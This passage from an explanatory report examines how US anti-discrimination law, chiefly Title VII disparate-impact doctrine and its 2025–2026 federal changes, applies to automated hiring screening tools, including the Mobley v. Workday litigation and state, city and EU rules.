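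A tool's false-negative rate also doesn't matter at the first question, which is whether pass rates differ between groups. A claim against the earlier tool with equal pass rates would fail there, even though its false-negative rates were 20% and 60%. An employer would have to defend the tool with equal false-negative rates, because its pass rates were 45% and 31%.

Courts sometimes narrow the comparison to applicants who meet a basic requirement, such as holding a licence. They can't narrow it to everyone who would do the job well, because nobody has a list of those people. If they could, they would be comparing true-positive rates, and the first question would become whether the screening meets the equal opportunity criterion. An individual's ability matters more after the plaintiffs win, when an employer can avoid giving someone back pay by showing that it would have rejected them anyway.

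The disparity has to come from a particular practice. Title VII allows a court to treat a whole process as one practice if an applicant can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. This could matter for a model that combines hundreds of features.

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is the most important case for screening tools because it concerned a selection process whose later stages had reversed the effects of the first. Connecticut required candidates for permanent welfare supervisor posts to pass a written test before it considered anything else about them.

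| | Black candidates (48) | White candidates (259) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 54% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Promoted in the end | 23% | 14% | 1.70 |

The state argued that nobody had a valid claim because the final result favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not make up for excluding those who failed the test. The four employees who sued had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years, so they look a lot like qualified candidates the test missed, although the Court did not need to decide whether they were good at the job.

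An employer therefore can't excuse its screening software by pointing to a balanced set of hires. The problem is reversed with the equal shortlists that Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated, where the first stage is balanced but the interviews that follow are unequal. An applicant could challenge those interviews separately.

### Does the tool predict performance?

Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers much more often than white workers. The company had never studied whether either requirement predicted performance, and people it had hired before the diploma rule were doing the work satisfactorily. The Supreme Court held that when requirements have this effect, the employer must show that they relate to the job.

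Four years later, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* showed how closely judges might examine such evidence. Shortly before trial, a paper mill had hired a psychologist to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' judgements. The Court found several faults:

- Supervisors had judged which of two workers was better without any clear standard, so nobody could tell what they had been rating.
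- The tests correlated with the judgements in some groups of jobs and not in others.
- The study mostly concerned people near the top of their line of work, while the mill used the tests to fill entry-level jobs.
- The workers in the study were experienced and white. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white.

The same faults appear in modern tools. Under *Albemarle*, an employer using a model trained to recognise current employees, as pymetrics's models were, would still need evidence that the score predicts good work.

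Accuracy evidence matters most at this stage, where it serves as evidence of validity. In the two-group example, the correlation between score and being qualified is about 0.50, well above the GATB's average of roughly 0.3. A correlation that high, based on sound outcome labels, would give an employer a strong defence even though its tool misses 47% of group B's qualified people. A tool that was 95% accurate because it rejected everyone would provide no such evidence, since its decisions would not vary and so could not correlate with being qualified.

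The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued together in 1978, explained how to carry out a validity study. Their passage on fairness came closest to addressing unequal errors. Where one group typically scored lower and large enough samples were available, employers were to check whether the difference in scores matched a difference in job performance. This check is closer to Cleary's rule than to Cole's because it tests whether scores underrate a group, so a calibrated tool could pass it with any false-negative rate.

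### Was there a less discriminatory alternative?

Under the third question, an applicant can challenge the claim that closing a gap reduces accuracy. The skills exercise described earlier would raise the impact ratio from 0.5 to 0.83 and make the tool more accurate. An applicant who could prove that would have a good case against an employer that refused to use the exercise, unless it was expensive. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices wrote that cost and other burdens matter when courts judge whether an alternative would work as well.

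But the applicant has to find the alternative, usually with the employer's data and a paid expert, and show that it is likely to work on new applicants.

In practice, "less discriminatory" means a smaller difference in pass rates. Suppose a better model replaced the earlier tool, which passes 40 people from each group of 100. If the new model still passed 40 people from group B but all 40 were qualified, instead of 20, it would cut that group's missed qualified candidates from 30 to 10. But the pass rates would be the same, so the model wouldn't reduce disparate impact, and group B's applicants couldn't use this doctrine to make the employer adopt it. The employer would have its own reasons to want the better model.

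### Which corrections are legal

The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for employers trying to close a gap, so it rules out both the National Academies committee's adjustment and the group thresholds that Hardt and colleagues describe. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a machine-learning score counts as a "test". An employer would gain little by arguing that it doesn't, because treating two applicants with the same score differently because of their race is intentional discrimination, and Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defence to that.

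*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do once it has seen a test's results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. The pass rates were 58% for white candidates (25 of 43), 32% for Black candidates (6 of 19) and 20% for Hispanic candidates (3 of 15). The city threw out the results, along with those of a captains' exam, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued and won 5–4 in the Supreme Court. The Court held that an employer may discard results for that reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The gap in pass rates wasn't enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

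The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Many corrections therefore remain available to employers.

| Correction | Position under Title VII |
|---|---|
| Add points or lower the threshold for one group | Illegal since 1991 |
| Hold a lottery among only one group's low scorers | Almost certainly illegal |
| Lower the threshold, or hold a lottery, for everyone | Legal, since race plays no part |
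| Fix biased labels, drop a proxy or add a work sample before the next round | Generally legal |
| Train several models and use the one with the smallest gap | Disputed |
| Give the model each applicant's race as an input | Probably illegal |
| Cancel a round's results because of their racial pattern | Legal only with a strong basis in evidence |

Choosing among models is the hardest case because the employer looks at race when it compares them, but the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. *Ricci*'s remark about design supports allowing this choice, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Yet Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and it would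 be odd if adopting one voluntarily broke the same statute. An employer can reduce the risk by having a reason that doesn't depend on race. For example, it could choose the skills exercise because it finds 15 more qualified people.

Even measuring the gap can create legal risk. In the earlier lottery example, rejected minority applicants were twice as likely as rejected majority applicants to get a second look. That difference makes sense statistically, but it could be hard to defend legally. Sampling 10% of each group would avoid it but require 100 more interviews.

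Employers have also lost some protection for race-conscious programmes. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed certain voluntary affirmative action plans. Both decisions stand but predate the ban on adjusting scores. In mid-2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on such plans. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

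### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC directed its staff to close disparate-impact complaints by late September that year, according to a summary on Mondaq. Its enforcement plan of 4 June 2026 formally prioritizes intentional discrimination, the National Law Review reports.

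Five days after that plan, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers towards quotas, and that the doctrine is valid only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It would therefore change how courts handle all three questions:

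- **Disparity.** Applicants would have to allege facts showing that a specific practice caused the gap when they first file the case, and prove it later.
- **Job-relatedness.** Courts would presume that selection procedures relate to the job. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- **Alternatives.** Applicants would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost. If that was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

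Under this reading, an employer would hardly need the accuracy argument, because it could defend a tool that sounded relevant to the job without measuring how well it predicted performance. The office also objects to the Uniform Guidelines' paperwork, counting 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance. That objection has some merit for small employers, but a shorter form could reduce the paperwork while still requiring evidence that the tool predicts performance.

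The presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, which puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because the office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the two kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost that case over. The office responds that Duke Power had run segregated workplaces, so there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Court based its decision on the effect of the requirements and the lack of evidence that they were related to the job.

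The office's position on alternatives has more support, since *Ricci* also refers to an "equally valid" alternative. But Congress didn't write the words "equally effective", so the office has to put them in square brackets when it quotes the statute.

On 1 July, former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that:

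- Title VII has banned practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964, so it was never only about motive.
- The Justice Department relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and neglects how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination claim.
- The department gives no evidence that the established reading pressures employers into decisions based on race.
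- *Louisiana v. Callais*, the 2026 voting-rights decision on which the department draws, arose from deliberate redistricting by race and says little about job tests.

They also call disparate impact one of the few legal rules that make employers examine automated decision systems. This seems right in the United States, where most screening software has no other federal check. They have the better argument on the main points of statutory text. But the Supreme Court has narrowed a similar doctrine in voting law, and it may be more receptive to the Justice Department's view than the lower courts are.

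For now, the opinion doesn't change a private applicant's legal options. It lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII. They may also face claims under state law.

The EEOC went further on 8 December 2026, when it voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the commission approved a final rule, which the agency had projected for November. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, had removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July.

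Disparate-impact liability survives the vote because it comes from the statute. Courts had treated the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb and can continue to use significance tests. The vote may have a greater effect on the second question. In *Albemarle*, the Court measured the paper mill's study against an earlier set of EEOC guidelines, so employers may now argue that courts should no longer give the detailed requirements any weight. The faults the Court found would remain whatever the EEOC's rules are. For example, a study of experienced white workers is poor evidence about inexperienced Black applicants.

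The commission also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' yearly reports on the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Those reports could not show a false-negative rate because they counted employees rather than applicants, but the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

### What the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday have to show

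The largest American legal test of screening software is a private lawsuit. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed people with age claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused another request to dismiss claims, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

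The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes claiming race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and moved to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Judge Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. She has not ruled on whether the software discriminates.

To proceed as a class, the plaintiffs must show that a common practice affected its members, so that one trial could settle the main questions for all of them. Workday replies that the plaintiffs are challenging three different features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built these features using different data, and each customer decides whether to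 turn them on and how to configure them.

That variety is a serious obstacle to a class action. It could also cause problems for Workday's customers later. If the software works differently for each job, they can't use a single validity study to show that it is job-related for all of them.

The plaintiffs also have to show that Workday's software scored or sorted them and that this caused a disparity. Workday says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people in the age collective. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

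The last point is weaker than it sounds because most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere. A list of bad outcomes therefore can't show whether the software made them more likely for one group. Better evidence would be a comparison of each group's pass rates at the same employers before and after they enabled a feature, adjusted for changes in who applied. The plaintiffs would need this evidence for race and sex as well as age.

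If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, the case will turn to job-relatedness and alternatives, and Workday or its customers will have to produce evidence of how well the software predicts job performance. The age claims fall under a separate statute, which lets an employer defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age and doesn't require it to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't cover age claims. The plaintiffs would never have to show what share of qualified older or Black applicants the software rejected, although such a finding would be powerful evidence.

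### City, state and European rules

Local and state governments have added their own requirements, and the European Union regulates the software itself.

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Measure of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Independent audit every year, published summary, notice to candidates | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
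| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | No unjustified disparate impact from automated systems; keep records for four years | None prescribed |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect, no postcodes as a proxy, notice to applicants | None prescribed |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Postponed to June 2026, with a replacement under debate | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments | None prescribed |
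| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Postponed to December 2027 | Risk management, checks on data, human oversight, stated accuracy | Performance for particular groups, where appropriate |

New York's law is the only one of the five that prescribes a calculation, which is based on pass rates. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely used it. In December 2025, state comptroller auditors reviewing the city's enforcement found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

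California's regulations give employers the clearest reason to investigate whether they are missing qualified candidates. The regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the tests' quality, how recent they were, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer could include estimated false-negative rates in that evidence, but an applicant could also use those estimates against the employer. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require employers to tell applicants about significant automated decisions and, in some cases, let them opt out or appeal.

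Illinois law focuses on effects, as *Griggs* did, and its ban on postcodes covers one of the proxies most likely to carry past segregation into a score. Colorado's law was the most ambitious state law when it passed, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. In 2026 the legislature took up a narrower replacement based on notices, explanations and human review, with a start date in January 2027. Employers there should check the current text. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. That would prevent an employer from blaming the software, but not necessarily from proving that the software is job-related.

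Executive Order 14281 directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Until a court rules that it does, employers have to comply with both federal and state law.

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the start of its duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. EU law already bans indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral criterion that disadvantages a group, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The Act also requires the provider, before selling the system, to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, reach an appropriate level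 of accuracy and state that level in the instructions.

Where appropriate, those instructions must also describe how the system performs for the groups on which employers will use it. The Act doesn't specify a measure. A vendor could report overall accuracy for each group, which in the two-group example would be 76% for group A and 73% for group B, and the tool would seem to treat them almost equally. An employer would learn much more about whom it was likely to miss from the false-negative rates of 20% and 47%.
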